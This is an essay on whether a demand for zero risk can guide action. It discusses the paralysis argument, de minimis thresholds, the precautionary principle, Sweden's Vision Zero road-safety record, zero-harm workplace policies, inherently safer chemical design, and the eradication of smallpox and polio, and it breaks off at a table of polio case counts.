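Moral philosophers meet the same difficulty when they extend rights to cover risks. If Ann has a right that Bob not kill her, perhaps she also has a right that he do nothing to raise her chance of dying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such a right would forbid Bob to drive in the town where she lives, as would a strict duty never to raise anyone's risk. Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff's survey of the philosophical literature, *The Moral Problem of Risk Imposition* (2012), calls this the problem of paralysis, since almost everything people do puts someone else at some risk.

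The obvious alternative to demanding zero risk is to set a cut-off. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, considers whether an action violates a person's rights if its expected harm to him (probability times severity) reaches a certain value. But in the natural-rights tradition, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so the cut-off can be no higher than a penny's worth of harm. Suppose a death is as bad as losing $10 million. A penny's worth of harm is then a one-in-a-billion chance of death, and anyone who goes into a shop with a bad cold might impose a greater risk than that.

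Nozick also explains why people end up at the extremes. When they have to draw a line on a continuous scale of probabilities, any position other than zero or one looks arbitrary. Zero is also easy to state, and no committee has to set it, which probably explains much of its appeal.

Another approach is to let people impose risks if they compensate either those they hurt or everyone they endanger. Nozick finds the second scheme fairer in principle but enormously cumbersome, since somebody would have to calculate and pay compensation for every small risk. He also discusses legal scholar Charles Fried's suggestion that people would agree to a pool in which each person may impose normal risks on others and grants them the same freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar solution, in which everyone has a right against risk, but the right gives way when the risk belongs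 to a fair system that works to that person's advantage. For example, Bob may drive past Ann because she has the same freedom to drive past him. Nozick notices a flaw in Fried's pool, which is that a child killed by a car has borne the risk without ever getting to impose one.

An absolute right against imposed risk is less demanding than a demand for zero risk from every hazard, because it covers only the risks people impose on one another. Someone who lies still in an empty field may comply with it, even if lightning then kills her. So the right does, strictly speaking, permit at least one choice, though nobody could live that way for long.

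### The paralysis argument

In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) show that a much more ordinary morality can lead to the same inaction. They start from the common beliefs that doing harm is worse than allowing equal harm, and that the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons for doing equal good. They then consider a drive to the supermarket, which slightly delays other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of a few milliseconds is likely to change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg. With enough such delays, someone comes to exist who otherwise would not have, and that person's actions affect who is born later.

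Some of these people will cause fatal crashes. An average American motorist has three or four road accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in 1,000 involve deaths, so roughly one motorist in a hundred will be in a fatal accident. The same drive will also prevent deaths by replacing people who would have crashed with people who do not, and nobody can tell whether it will prevent more deaths than it causes.

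Someone who counts all deaths equally can call this a draw. But suppose that a death one causes counts double. Let the drive cause 1,000 deaths and prevent 1,000, and let staying at home merely allow 1,000 deaths and 1,000 rescues. Driving then scores

1,000 − (2 × 1,000) = −1,000,

and staying at home scores 1,000 − 1,000 = 0. (The numbers are invented, but any weight above one gives the same order.) A bag of groceries cannot make up the difference. The argument applies to nearly everything people do, so they ought to do as little as possible. Moving to a sealed bunker would not help, because someone has to buy the bunker, travel to it and stock it.

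MacAskill and Mogensen regard this conclusion as absurd. The published version of their paper, *The paralysis argument* (Mogensen and MacAskill 2021), recommends avoiding it by accepting a highly demanding duty to help others, with a focus on the distant future. If people can act in ways that they have reason to expect will improve the long run, remote harms and benefits no longer cancel out. This duty is a heavy burden to accept in order to justify ordinary activities such as shopping, but it can guide choices. The paralysing morality can also guide choices, because it ranks lying still above driving. A demand for zero risk from every hazard cannot provide even that ranking, since it forbids lying still as well.

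### Counting only the risks one adds

Many people who demand zero risk would say they mean only that whoever acts must not add any risk, so lightning doesn't count. In the river town, this rule lets the council leave the water untreated, because that adds no risk, and 30 people die each year. The rule forbids chlorination because the chlorine would cause two deaths, even though the treatment would prevent 29 deaths from infection.

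The council could instead count the net change in deaths. Chlorination lowers deaths by 27 a year, and shutting off the supply raises them by 38. The rule would then permit both chlorinating the water and leaving it alone, but give no reason to prefer chlorination.

Both versions avoid forbidding everything by dropping the rule that risk from every hazard must be zero. If the council counts only the deaths it adds, it is demanding zero risk from a named list of causes, which contains only the hazards it adds. A council that counts the net change in deaths is comparing its options with the status quo.

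A rule that covers acts and exempts omissions has similar results, and it also needs a way to tell acts from omissions. The council owns the pumps, so sending untreated river water through them could count as an act or as an omission to treat the water. If it is an act, the rule again forbids all three options; if it is an omission, the rule permits it, even though 30 people die.

It is hard to justify shortening the list further by leaving out harms that pass through another person's free choice. MacAskill and Mogensen give the example of an arms trader who can sell weapons to a brutal dictator and knows that a less scrupulous competitor will make the sale if he refuses. The trader should still refuse, which is hard to explain if the dictator's choices mean that the trader would have no part in the killings.

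### Ignoring very small risks

Everybody ignores some risks. Few people, for example, check that the ceiling is safe before they sit down to dinner. Philosophers and regulators call a risk *de minimis* if it is small enough to ignore, and some laws contain cut-offs of this kind. A cut-off at 5 in 100,000 a year would let the river town choose, because chlorination, at 3 in 100,000, is the only one of its three options that passes. A threshold can therefore guide a choice where a demand for zero risk cannot, though this doesn't show that the threshold is a sound principle.

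A single probability cut-off for all harms cannot be right. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine someone about to press a button that will bring her a modest benefit but has a chance, just below the cut-off, of killing one person. Then she learns that the button has the same chance of killing a million people instead. Clearly she should reconsider, so the cut-off must at least fall as the harm grows.

Whether a risk falls below a threshold also depends on how people divide up the list. In the river town, infection kills 30 in 100,000 a year. If an official lists ten diseases separately, with 3 deaths each, each falls below the threshold of 5, and the council can ignore them all and declare the river water harmless. Applying the threshold to the total prevents this, but then somebody has to estimate and add up all the small risks before ignoring them, so the threshold saves no work.

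Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, conclude that thresholds for ignoring small risks have no place in a theory of how people should decide. Either following the principle would mean ignoring things that nobody should ignore, such as the sure death of a person, or people with ordinary abilities and information cannot follow it. For example, if a lottery picks one of a million people to die, each person's risk is one in a million, which many would dismiss, but somebody is certain to die.

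Cut-offs have two main defences. According to *Why De Minimis?* (2007), they could be justified only by policymakers' limited rationality, since perfectly rational policymakers would not need to leave anything out. Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, defends a threshold based on how abnormal an event would be, instead of the probability threshold most writers use. The council could not ignore typhoid from untreated river water under Smith's threshold, because it is not abnormal, however finely the official divides the list. Lundgren and Stefánsson have objected to this version too.

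Ignoring tiny risks is easy to defend as a shortcut for busy people, but it looks shaky as a basic moral principle. Neither judgment supports a demand for zero risk from every hazard, because a risk that someone has good reason to ignore is still a risk, and a rule that lets people ignore it no longer demands zero.

### As close to zero as possible

Another way to weaken the demand is to ask people to get as close to zero risk as they can. This is the least-total-risk rule in other words, so in the river town it requires chlorination. Because it ranks all the options, it always permits at least one. Unlike a pass-fail demand for zero, it requires estimates of probability, but only the differences between options matter. A hazard that threatens every option equally doesn't affect the choice, even if nobody has listed it.

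The trouble with this rule is that it sets no limit on what people must give up. If a second treatment plant would cut the town's yearly deaths from 3 to 2.99 and use up the entire school budget, the rule favours the plant, unless closing the schools costs lives too. Sunstein notes that large expenditures are themselves associated with worse health, so a full count of the risks would sometimes stop the spending. It would not always do so, and a town can reasonably want schools for reasons other than safety. (Zero may still have a use as an ideal that nobody expects to reach, but an ideal does not have to pick one of three options by Tuesday.)

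### "Not until it is shown to be safe"

A similar demand, that anything new be shown to be safe, does guide action. Suppose the town already chlorinates its water, and a company offers an additive to improve the taste. A councillor wants to refuse the additive until the company shows that it is safe. Until then, the council can keep supplying the water it has. The demand works because it applies only to the new activity. The status quo serves as the baseline, and whoever wants to change it has to prove that the change is safe.

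Many strong versions of the precautionary principle have this form. One, which Sunstein takes from the lawyer Richard Stewart, would prohibit activities with an uncertain potential for substantial harm unless their supporters can show that they present "no appreciable risk". The president of the environmental group Friends of the Earth went further in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, where he favoured preventing such activities until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur. A company could plausibly meet Stewart's standard for a flavouring. Proving that no damage will ever occur is much harder, so the second standard comes close to a permanent ban. Even a permanent ban can guide the council's choice, though, as long as the existing water is good.

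The defence fails where the status quo is bad. A patient with a fatal disease cannot safely wait, and Sunstein is right that delay can kill just as a dangerous drug can. If the council had demanded proof that chlorine was safe while people were still drinking from the river, 27 more people would have died in each year of waiting than if it had chlorinated the water.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the precautionary principle in international treaties and European law allows, and often recommends, measures against a danger that scientists have reasonable grounds to suspect but cannot yet conclusively show to exist. It is not a general instruction to be cautious, and it does not require zero risk.

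The philosopher Daniel Steel gives a fuller defence in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014). He argues that a usable version of the principle specifies a kind of harm, a level of evidence for it, and a precaution to take in response. He also requires consistency, so nobody may use a version of the principle to recommend a precaution that the same version would recommend against. If the precaution itself triggers the principle, people have to change the specified harm, the level of evidence or the precaution. Finally, he requires efficiency, which means choosing the less costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test.

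The river town's council might adopt this version of the principle: if there is good evidence that a way of supplying water kills more than 10 in 100,000 people a year, replace it. Untreated river water, which kills 30, triggers the principle. Shutting off the supply would kill 68 and trigger it too, so the council cannot consistently recommend that as the cure. Chlorination kills 3, so it passes. If "more than 10 in 100,000" becomes "anyone, from any cause" and "good evidence" becomes "any possibility", the principle becomes an all-hazards zero. Chlorination and the free filter then both trigger it, and the council has no precaution left to recommend.

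## Can an unreachable zero still be a sensible goal?

In October 1997 the Swedish parliament adopted Vision Zero as the country's road safety policy. Its long-term goal is that no one should die or be seriously injured in road traffic. In 2025, 203 people died on Swedish roads. Sweden used zero as a goal to work towards and kept its roads open, whereas a rule permitting only options without risk would have required closing them in 1997.

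Road safety experts at the national road administration, under Claes Tingvall, had devised the policy two years earlier (Eveby and Håkansson, 2024, *Vision Zero*). Until then, officials had mostly blamed crashes on drivers and tried to make them behave better. Vision Zero assumes that people will keep making mistakes and makes the designers of roads and vehicles responsible for keeping those mistakes from killing anyone.

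### What the goal covers

Vision Zero is a named-cause zero, because it covers only harm from road traffic. It also covers only severe harm, not minor injuries or dented cars. This limit affects what engineers build. When a roundabout replaces traffic lights, crashes tend to become more frequent, but fewer people die because cars collide at lower speeds and less dangerous angles. The roundabout is therefore progress under Vision Zero, though it would be a setback if the goal were zero accidents.

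Some exclusions are harder to spot. A pedestrian who slips on an icy pavement and breaks a hip does not count as a road casualty. Eveby and Håkansson note that if such falls counted, they would be the most common type of accident with serious injuries.

The official count of deaths has also changed in scope. According to Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2025 Kvalitetsdeklaration* (2026), a quality report from Sweden's transport statistics agency, the figures for 1994 to 2002 include suicides and deaths from illness. Those for 2003 to 2009 include suicides but not deaths from illness, and those since 2010 include neither. The count now omits a driver who dies of a heart attack at the wheel, but includes one who faints and dies from the crash.

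*Suicid i vägtrafik*, a fact sheet from the Swedish suicide research centre NASP, puts road suicides at about 28 a year, around a tenth of all road traffic deaths. Trafikanalys' *Uppföljning av de transportpolitiska målen 2026* (2026) explains that the national targets for 2030 count suicides only on the railways, although people who work on road safety also aim to reduce them on the roads.

### Four criteria for a goal

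In 2005 the philosophers Karin Edvardsson and Sven Ove Hansson proposed judging a goal by whether setting it helps people achieve it. A goal can help by showing people what to do or by making them want to do it. They argued that it should be:

- precise, so that people know which way to go, how far and by when;
- possible to evaluate, so that they can tell how close they have come;
- approachable, so that they can get closer to it, even if they can never reach it;
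- motivating, so that they act on it.

Each criterion is a matter of degree. In *Rational policy goals*, Rosencrantz (2006) went through the criteria one by one. In *Vision Zero*, Rosencrantz, Edvardsson and Hansson (2007) applied them to the Swedish policy and concluded that it is not irrational.

Vision Zero gives a direction and an end point but no deadline. Rosencrantz worried that it could therefore never be too late to achieve the goal, and that the government could replace any interim target it missed with an easier one. The worry was reasonable. In 1998 the government set a target of at most 270 deaths in 2007, according to Trafikverket's *En samlad redovisning av trafiksäkerhetsarbetet*, a progress report from the transport administration. Sweden missed it, and a later target gave the country until 2020 to get down to 220. (It met that one, with 204 deaths in the first year of the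 pandemic.)

Progress is easy to judge on deaths alone, but the goal also covers serious injuries and does not specify how to weigh them against deaths. Suppose deaths fall by 20 in a year and serious injuries rise by 300. If a serious injury counts as a tenth of a death, total harm has risen by the equivalent of 10 deaths. If it counts as a twentieth, total harm has fallen by the equivalent of 5. Rosencrantz found that deaths had fallen since 1997 while serious injuries had not, so this was already a practical problem in 2006.

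Rosencrantz had the least trouble with approachability, since there are many ways to make roads safer. Gotland, a Swedish island county with about 60,000 people, even reached zero road deaths in 2025, according to Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2025* (2026). But Gotland has had one of the highest road death rates in Sweden over the past ten years, so the zero was probably mostly luck.

Rosencrantz left open whether the goal motivates people, because answering that requires evidence about how they react to it. He still judged that Vision Zero meets all four criteria at least minimally.

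This is a modest result. Two of the three people who wrote the 2007 paper had written the criteria themselves, though not to defend Vision Zero. A goal of halving road deaths by 2035 would also meet the criteria, and it would be more precise. The criteria can therefore show that an unreachable zero is a reasonable goal, but not that it is better than a reachable one.

### Objections to utopian goals

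Edvardsson Björnberg (2008), in *Utopian Goals*, discusses four objections to utopian goals: they are too imprecise to guide action, too far-reaching to guide it, counterproductive, and morally objectionable. She tentatively defends such goals with replies that weaken each objection.

Some evidence supports the first objection. Elvebakk and Steiro studied Norway's version of Vision Zero in 2009 and found that politicians, officials and campaigners each interpreted it differently. Defenders of the policy, including Edvardsson Björnberg, accept that the goal of zero needs more precise subgoals, with dates and a clear division of responsibility.

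They answer the second objection by arguing that people can approach a goal without reaching it. Political movements have fought for liberty and justice for centuries on that basis. Governments treat every manslaughter as a failure and don't usually look for the economically optimal number, but they still limit what they spend on the police.

The third objection is that people give up when they see that they will always fail. Psychologists have found that harder goals generally produce more effort up to a point, beyond which frustration can set in. Most of the 20 Swedish local politicians interviewed for a study published in 2005 called Vision Zero important but unrealistic. Some thought an impossible vision was meaningless, while others thought it was the only morally acceptable goal. Wong and colleagues reported in 2006 that road deaths fell overall in 14 countries after the countries adopted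 numerical targets. This is better evidence for interim targets, such as 220 deaths by 2020, than for a goal of zero.

Rune Elvik, a Norwegian road safety researcher, raised one of several moral objections in 1999. He argued that eliminating road deaths could leave so little money for preventing other deaths that total mortality could rise. He based part of his argument on a statistical link between income and mortality, and critics reply that nobody can reliably convert a loss of income into a number of deaths. That criticism doesn't affect his simpler point that money spent on crash barriers can't also be spent on cancer wards.

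Defenders respond that Vision Zero does not put safety above everything else, because if it did, Sweden would have had to stop all traffic immediately. They treat compromises between safety and cost as temporary, to be improved on as soon as possible. This describes Swedish practice well, but the critics' stricter reading has a basis in what Tingvall himself wrote in 1997, that people must always take an opportunity to save life unless a more cost-effective measure would bring the same benefit.

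Others call the policy paternalistic. Defenders point out that speed limits and alcohol interlocks (devices that stop a car from starting if the driver has been drinking) protect other people as well as the driver. That is a good answer for drunk driving but a poor one for bicycle helmets, which the Swedish authorities also promote but which mainly protect the cyclist.

In New York, which adopted Vision Zero in 2014, the main complaint is about policing. Lee (2018) reports that in 2017 the police confiscated more than 900 electric bikes, mostly from immigrant delivery workers, although such bikes had caused few injuries. The Swedish policy relies mainly on safer design, but a goal of zero does not determine whether a city rebuilds a junction or sends police officers to it.

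### How a barrier prevents deaths

The clearest example of Swedish design is the 2+1 road. On an ordinary country road, only paint separates oncoming cars, which may be approaching each other at a combined speed of 160 km/h. If a driver nods off and drifts across the line, people in both vehicles may die. A 2+1 road has two lanes in one direction, one in the other, and a barrier between them, so a driver who drifts hits the barrier instead of an oncoming vehicle. The middle lane switches direction every few kilometres, so drivers on both sides can regularly overtake without facing oncoming traffic.

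Engineers can fit this layout into an existing 13-metre road without widening it. Sweden opened its first 2+1 road in 1998, on a route with many fatal crashes, and Johansson estimated in 2009 that the design cuts deaths by around 80%. (A road that engineers choose for its bad record would probably improve somewhat anyway, but that could hardly explain most of so large a fall.)

A barrier works whatever made the car cross the line. NASP found that 76% of drivers who killed themselves in traffic did so on ordinary two-lane roads, and only about 2% on roads with a barrier of this kind. The researchers think barriers probably prevent some suicides, but want further study of whether drivers go to other roads instead. Barriers also require planners to replace dangerous left turns and find other routes for pedestrians and cyclists, and Eveby and Håkansson regret that planners sometimes neglect these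 routes.

Where pedestrians share a street with cars, a barrier is often impractical, so the policy relies on low speeds. A car's kinetic energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so at 30 km/h it has (30/50)² = 36% of the energy it has at 50 km/h, and a pedestrian is much more likely to survive being hit.

### The Swedish record

| Year | Official road deaths | Non-accidental deaths in the count |
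|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 541 | suicide and illness |
| 2005 | 440 | suicide |
| 2019 | 221 | none |
| 2020 | 204 | none |
| 2025 | 203 | none |

The 2025 total is the lowest since the Second World War and 62% below the 1997 total, but the two totals do not cover the same kinds of death. Adding an average year's 28 suicides to the 2025 total gives 231, a fall of 57%. Adding deaths from illness would make the fall a little smaller still. The improvement is still large, especially as the population has grown.

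Sweden has done less well on serious injuries, the other half of the goal. Trafikverket estimates that there are about 4,600 a year and that the number is rising. The police recorded only 1,529 severe injuries in 2025, but they miss most cases. In 2014, they reported 239 severely injured cyclists, while hospitals kept 3,164 cyclists for at least 24 hours after traffic accidents.

It is hard to say how much of the fall in deaths is due to Vision Zero. According to Trafikverket, deaths had already dropped from 762 to 551 a year between mid-1993 and mid-1994, well before the policy existed. They also did not fall steadily after Sweden's parliament adopted it. While the 2007 target was still in force, parliament's transport committee noted with concern that deaths and serious injuries had risen for two years.

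Road deaths in Denmark fell 72%, from 522 in 1996 (a preliminary count in Trafikministeriet's *Hver ulykke er én for meget*, 1997) to 145 in 2024 (Steffensen, Ravn and colleagues, *Trafikulykker 2024*, 2025). Sweden's fell 61% between 1997 and 2024. Denmark started with a much higher death rate per head, so it had more room to improve. It also adopted a similar vision, under the slogan "every accident is one too many", so the comparison does not show what would have happened without such a vision.

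Comparing countries can also hide some of the policy's effects, because the same cars are sold in different countries. In the 1990s a Swedish group of officials, researchers, insurers and manufacturers found that only 40% of car occupants who died in crashes had been wearing seat belts. The group wrote a specification for a seat belt reminder, which later became part of Europe's main car safety ratings. A 2008 study found that 97.5% of people wore belts in cars with a reminder, against 85.8% in cars without one. If the reminders saved lives in Denmark, Sweden's policy deserves some of the credit, but those saved lives would make the policy look less effective in a comparison of the two countries.

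The strongest case for the policy therefore rests on particular measures, such as barriers, whose effects researchers can estimate directly. No one knows how many barriers Sweden would have built under a less ambitious goal.

The next interim target is at most 133 deaths in 2030. To meet it, Sweden would have to cut deaths by about 8% a year from the 2025 level. NASP found that accidental deaths fell by about 2.5% a year between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, there would be about 179 deaths in 2030, and it would take another 210 years for deaths to drop below one a year.

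### Zero harm at work

Many employers have similar goals, under names such as "zero harm" and "target zero". Emmitt Nelson, who chaired an American construction industry task force on zero accidents, gave a well-known argument for them in 1996. In his example, a firm with 100 employees has had five injuries in a year that kept someone off work, and its owner sets a target of two for the next year. Nelson argues that all 100 employees now think it would be acceptable for them to have such an injury, as long as the firm has not yet reached two. In his view, only a target of zero makes it clear to everyone that injuries are unacceptable.

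The argument would also imply that Sweden's target for 2030 treats 133 deaths as acceptable, and few people would read it that way. A target of two can simply mean that the owner expects to prevent three of last year's five injuries and has not yet worked out how to prevent the others. Nelson has a better point that managers may relax once they have met a target, but a long-term goal of zero with interim targets addresses that problem.

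Some results supporters cite are less impressive than they look. Builders worked 80 million hours on the venues for the 2012 London Olympics, under a strict safety policy, and nobody died. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 40,000 years of work. British construction at the time had very roughly 2.5 deaths per 100,000 workers a year, so an ordinary project of that size would average one death and have about a 37% chance of none. In Finland, workplaces that joined a zero-accident network reduced their accidents more than others did, but they had volunteered, and firms that volunteer for safety programmes may already be better at safety.

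The best-known evidence against zero policies comes from *UK construction safety* (Sherratt and Dainty, 2017). Sherratt and Dainty compared large construction firms with and without these policies, using four years of accident data from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. They suggested there might be a "zero paradox", in which working towards zero makes fatal and life-changing accidents more likely, perhaps because it discourages people from discussing and learning from what goes wrong.

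According to Neucom's *Zero harm safety management and safety differently*, a critique of the study, the firms came from the top 20 by turnover, and the researchers used their websites to identify which had zero policies. The data contained four deaths and 214 major injuries. Four deaths are far too few to compare the two groups. If half the work took place at firms with zero policies and the policies made no difference, all four deaths would still occur at those firms one time in 16.

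The 214 injuries are more informative, but a website does not show what happens on a building site. Firms that do more dangerous work may also be more eager to advertise zero harm. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker praised the study for controlling such influences as well as a real-world study could. Even so, the study gives no good reason to think that zero policies cause deaths, though it should make firms doubt that adopting the slogan prevents them.

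Dekker himself argues that zero policies encourage people to hide injuries. A worker may keep quiet about a broken finger for fear of blame, and a manager may do the same to protect a bonus. If a site has ten injuries a year and its staff stop reporting half of them, its recorded injuries fall by 50% although nobody is safer. This criticism is plausible wherever people gain from a low count, whether the target is zero or two. It hardly applies to deaths on Swedish roads, because statisticians check police reports against autopsies and the national register of causes of death.

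Hidden injuries would also have distorted Sherratt and Dainty's comparison. If firms with zero policies concealed more injuries than other firms, they would look safer in the data than they were.

Workplace policies often differ from Vision Zero in two other ways. Many cover every injury, however small. The British builder Laing O'Rourke moved away from this in 2015 to concentrate on preventing deaths, but the union UCATT objected that small injuries can cost workers significant pay, Construction Management reported. Some policies also put the responsibility on workers. The head of Bechtel, a large American construction company, said that accidents occur mainly because of someone's unsafe behaviour. Vision Zero set out to replace this same view of drivers. Sherratt (2014), in *Exploring 'Zero Target' safety programmes in the UK construction industry*, notes that such programmes may inspire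 some people and alienate others, who think the goal is unattainable in such a dangerous industry.

### Direction and permission

Suppose a country road has ten deaths a year, and a barrier would reduce them to two. If only roads with zero deaths are allowed, the road fails with or without the barrier. But if zero is a goal to move toward, building the barrier is clearly better, because two is closer to zero than ten.

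A government that weighs costs against benefits might well build the same barrier. But if preventing the last two deaths a year would cost more than it thinks they are worth preventing for, it could decide that two is the right number and stop looking for ways to prevent them. Under Vision Zero, two deaths are still too many, so someone has to keep looking for a cheaper way to prevent them. Zwetsloot, Leka and Kines (2017), in *Vision Zero*, similarly describe the workplace version as a process rather than a target. This kind of goal doesn't determine how much to spend this year, so governments still need budgets and interim targets.

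Using one slogan for both purposes causes problems. Bechtel tells its employees, "If it's not safe, don't do it." This is sensible advice if "safe" means that the scaffolding is sound and everyone is wearing a harness, but not if it means that no accident is possible.

Sweden also sets conditions for permission, but roads can meet them. A country road may have a speed limit above 80 km/h only if a barrier separates the two directions, with an exception for roads with little traffic.

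## Zero risk from named causes

Engineers can satisfy Sweden's rule for fast roads because it deals with one danger, a collision with oncoming traffic. A named-cause zero has the same advantage because it covers only the causes on a stated list. Suppose a swimming pool disinfects its water with chlorine, a poisonous gas, which it keeps in cylinders. The manager can't promise that nobody will be harmed at the pool, but she may be able to promise that nobody will die this season from chlorine leaking from a cylinder. An inspector can check whether she kept that promise.

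To have a definite meaning and not mislead anyone, a claim of this kind has to meet four conditions:

- The list existed before anyone counted the harm.
- Someone can tell, for each harm, whether a cause on the list produced it.
- The claim comes with a period and its assumptions.
- Whoever makes the claim also reports the remaining risk, which is the risk from everything that is not on the list.

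The manager has to write the list before the season starts, because anyone can find dangers with zero injuries afterwards. Suppose the pool has 20 independent dangers, each with a 5% chance of hurting somebody in a season. The chance that none of them does is 0.95^20, or about 36%. But on average 19 of the 20 hurt nobody, so a manager who writes her list at the end of the season can nearly always fill it with dangers that did no harm.

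Attribution needs a rule. If a swimmer with asthma dies after a small leak, the manager may blame the asthma and the family may blame the gas. One possible rule is to count every death that would not have happened without the leak, whatever else contributed. (Makers of automated cars have a similar problem when they promise no crashes that the car causes.)

Confirming that a disease has caused no cases also takes a lot of work. Polio can suddenly paralyse a child's limbs, but so can other diseases, so health workers send stool samples from these patients to a laboratory. Khaama Press' *Afghanistan Records 4 New Polio Cases as 2026 Total Rises to 19* (2026) reports that Afghanistan had investigated 4,325 cases of sudden paralysis by early August 2026 and attributed 19 of them to wild poliovirus. Worldwide, countries had reported 53,300 such cases for the year by 11 August, according to the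 World Health Organization's tables in *Polio Global update* (2026). Ten were "compatible" with polio, meaning that experts could not rule it out. Another 9,399 had no final classification yet, and 2,703 of those had waited more than 90 days. A backlog of that size would make a count of zero wild polio cases much less convincing.

The pool manager's promise covers one season and assumes, for example, that nobody moves a cylinder out of the storeroom. The promise could be true even if she never mentioned the remaining risk, but parents might then think the pool is safe. Swimmers are far more likely to drown than to die of chlorine poisoning, so she should publish the pool's record of drownings and near-drownings next to her promise about the gas.

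### Removing the source

At a swimming pool, a gas alarm and an extractor fan make it less likely that chlorine from a leaking cylinder will reach the swimmers, but both can fail. If the pool replaces its chlorine cylinders with liquid bleach, the chance of a cylinder leak is zero, and protection from that hazard no longer depends on the alarm or the fan.

The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British company ICI, argued for this approach in a 1978 article called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". Four years earlier, an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, had killed 28 people after a temporary pipe gave way. The works held hundreds of tonnes of cyclohexane, a highly flammable liquid, largely because the reaction converted only about 6% of it on each pass and the rest had to go round again. Kletz asked why the plant had to hold so much cyclohexane,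 as well as how to build better pipes.

His approach became known as inherently safer design. Engineers can keep less of a dangerous substance, replace it with a safer one, use it under milder conditions, or simplify the plant so that operators have fewer chances to make mistakes. Only removing the substance completely reduces the risk from it to zero. A plant that holds two tonnes of cyclohexane instead of 200 can still have a fire, though a smaller one.

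In December 1984 about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a poisonous liquid that evaporates easily, escaped from a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The factory had a refrigeration unit to keep the liquid cool, a scrubber to neutralise escaping gas and a flare to burn it. But the refrigeration was off, the flare was out of service and the scrubber could not neutralise all the gas. The factory made methyl isocyanate at an intermediate stage of production, and Kletz pointed out that storing it was convenient but not essential.

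A factory could even make the same pesticide without methyl isocyanate. It would then have zero risk from that substance, but it would still need phosgene, which armies used as a poison gas in the First World War. Removing a hazard from one place can also move it to another. The swimming pool no longer stores chlorine because it uses bleach, but the factory that makes the bleach still stores chlorine.

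Removing a source of risk leaves open whether any of it remains and whether it could come back. Both questions arose after the eradication of smallpox.

### Smallpox

Smallpox killed at least 300 million people in the twentieth century, but no one is known to have died of it since 1978. Public health specialists call this eradication, a permanent reduction of new cases to zero worldwide. Nobody has to keep preventing an eradicated disease, because its source is gone. Specialists use "elimination" for zero new cases in a single country or region, where people still have to vaccinate in case the disease returns from abroad.

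Eradicating smallpox was possible mainly because the virus has no animal reservoir, meaning no other species in which it can survive. Yellow fever also infects monkeys, so mosquitoes can bring it back from the forest no matter how many people doctors vaccinate. Smallpox patients either died or recovered with lasting immunity, so the virus could persist only by spreading to new people. Smallpox also caused an obvious rash, which made cases easy to find.

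WHO approved a smallpox programme in 1958 but did not have a properly funded one until 1967, when the disease was still endemic (regularly present) in 32 countries and killed about two million people a year. The first step was to vaccinate at least 80% of the population in those countries. A patient who would infect five people in a population with no immunity will infect only one, on average, when 80% are immune. If more than 80% are immune, each round of infections is smaller than the last.

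Mass vaccination alone did not eradicate smallpox, because the virus could still spread among people the vaccinators had missed. So teams travelled to each outbreak, isolated the patients, searched for more cases and vaccinated everyone who might have been near an infected person. This worked because people with smallpox usually become infectious only once they feel ill, and because vaccination in the first few days after exposure can still prevent the disease. Countries also exchanged reports on where outbreaks remained. The last known patient in these outbreaks was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, who fell ill in October 1977 and survived.

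Ten months later Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, caught smallpox and died. She worked on the floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. An official inquiry concluded the virus had probably travelled through a duct, but a court cleared the university, and nobody has established how it reached her. Her mother caught the disease too and survived.

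So if someone had claimed after October 1977 that smallpox would never again break out from any source except a laboratory, the claim would still be true today. If they had left out the exception for laboratories, Parker's infection would have made it false within a year.

WHO declared the world free of smallpox in 1980. Laboratories destroyed their stocks or handed them over, and two official collections remain, one in Atlanta and one in Koltsovo, Russia. In 2014 government scientists found forgotten vials of the virus in a storeroom near Washington, two of which contained live virus. Even destroying every vial would not guarantee that the risk stays at zero. In 2018 Canadian researchers reported building horsepox, a related virus, from pieces of DNA ordered by mail.

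Keeping smallpox at zero therefore depends on the virus staying in its freezers and on nobody making more of it. If either condition fails, the harm could be greater than in 1978, because countries have stopped routine vaccination and most people now have no immunity. This is a limit on the claim, but a small one compared with two million deaths a year.

### Polio

Poliovirus has no animal reservoir either, but it is much harder to find than smallpox. Only about one infection in 200 leads to lasting paralysis, and most infected people have no symptoms. If 200 people catch the virus, the chance that none of them is paralysed is 0.995 to the 200th power, or about 37%. WHO took Nigeria off its list of endemic countries in 2015, after a year without a case. In 2016 it found wild virus there again, closely related to a strain that laboratories had last detected in 2011.

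A region can therefore become certified as free of wild polio only if all its countries show no spread of the wild virus for at least three years in a row, with good surveillance, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Polio Certification*. David Salisbury, who chairs the independent commission that certifies eradication, wants people to think beyond the number of patients. "This is not about cases. This is about viruses," he says in Vaccines Today's *How will we know when polio is dead?*

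Wild poliovirus has three types, and immunity to one does not reliably protect against the others. Healio's *A great achievement wild poliovirus type 3 eradicated globally* (2019) reports that the commission certified the eradication of wild type 2 in 2015 and wild type 3 in 2019. Wild type 1 remains endemic in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Lab Online's *Wild poliovirus type 3 eradicated worldwide* notes that type 3 is eradicated "apart from specimens locked in secure containment".

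In October 2025, 71 facilities in 21 countries still kept poliovirus of some kind, according to the Global Commission for Certification of Poliomyelitis Eradication's *Summary Report from the Twenty-seventh Meeting of the Global Commission for Certification* (2026). Only three had earned a full certificate of containment. The commission complained that it had no information about containment in the United States, which has 22 of the facilities.

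Vaccination itself is a larger problem. The oral vaccine contains live but weakened virus, which multiplies in the gut of a vaccinated child and can pass to other people. Where most children are immune, it soon dies out. Where few are, it can circulate for months, mutate and regain the power to paralyse. The result is called circulating vaccine-derived poliovirus. WHO counts it separately from the wild virus:

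| Virus | Cases of paralysis in 2025 | In 2026, up to 11 August |
|---|---|---|
| Wild type 1 | 52 | 18 |
| Wild types 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 |
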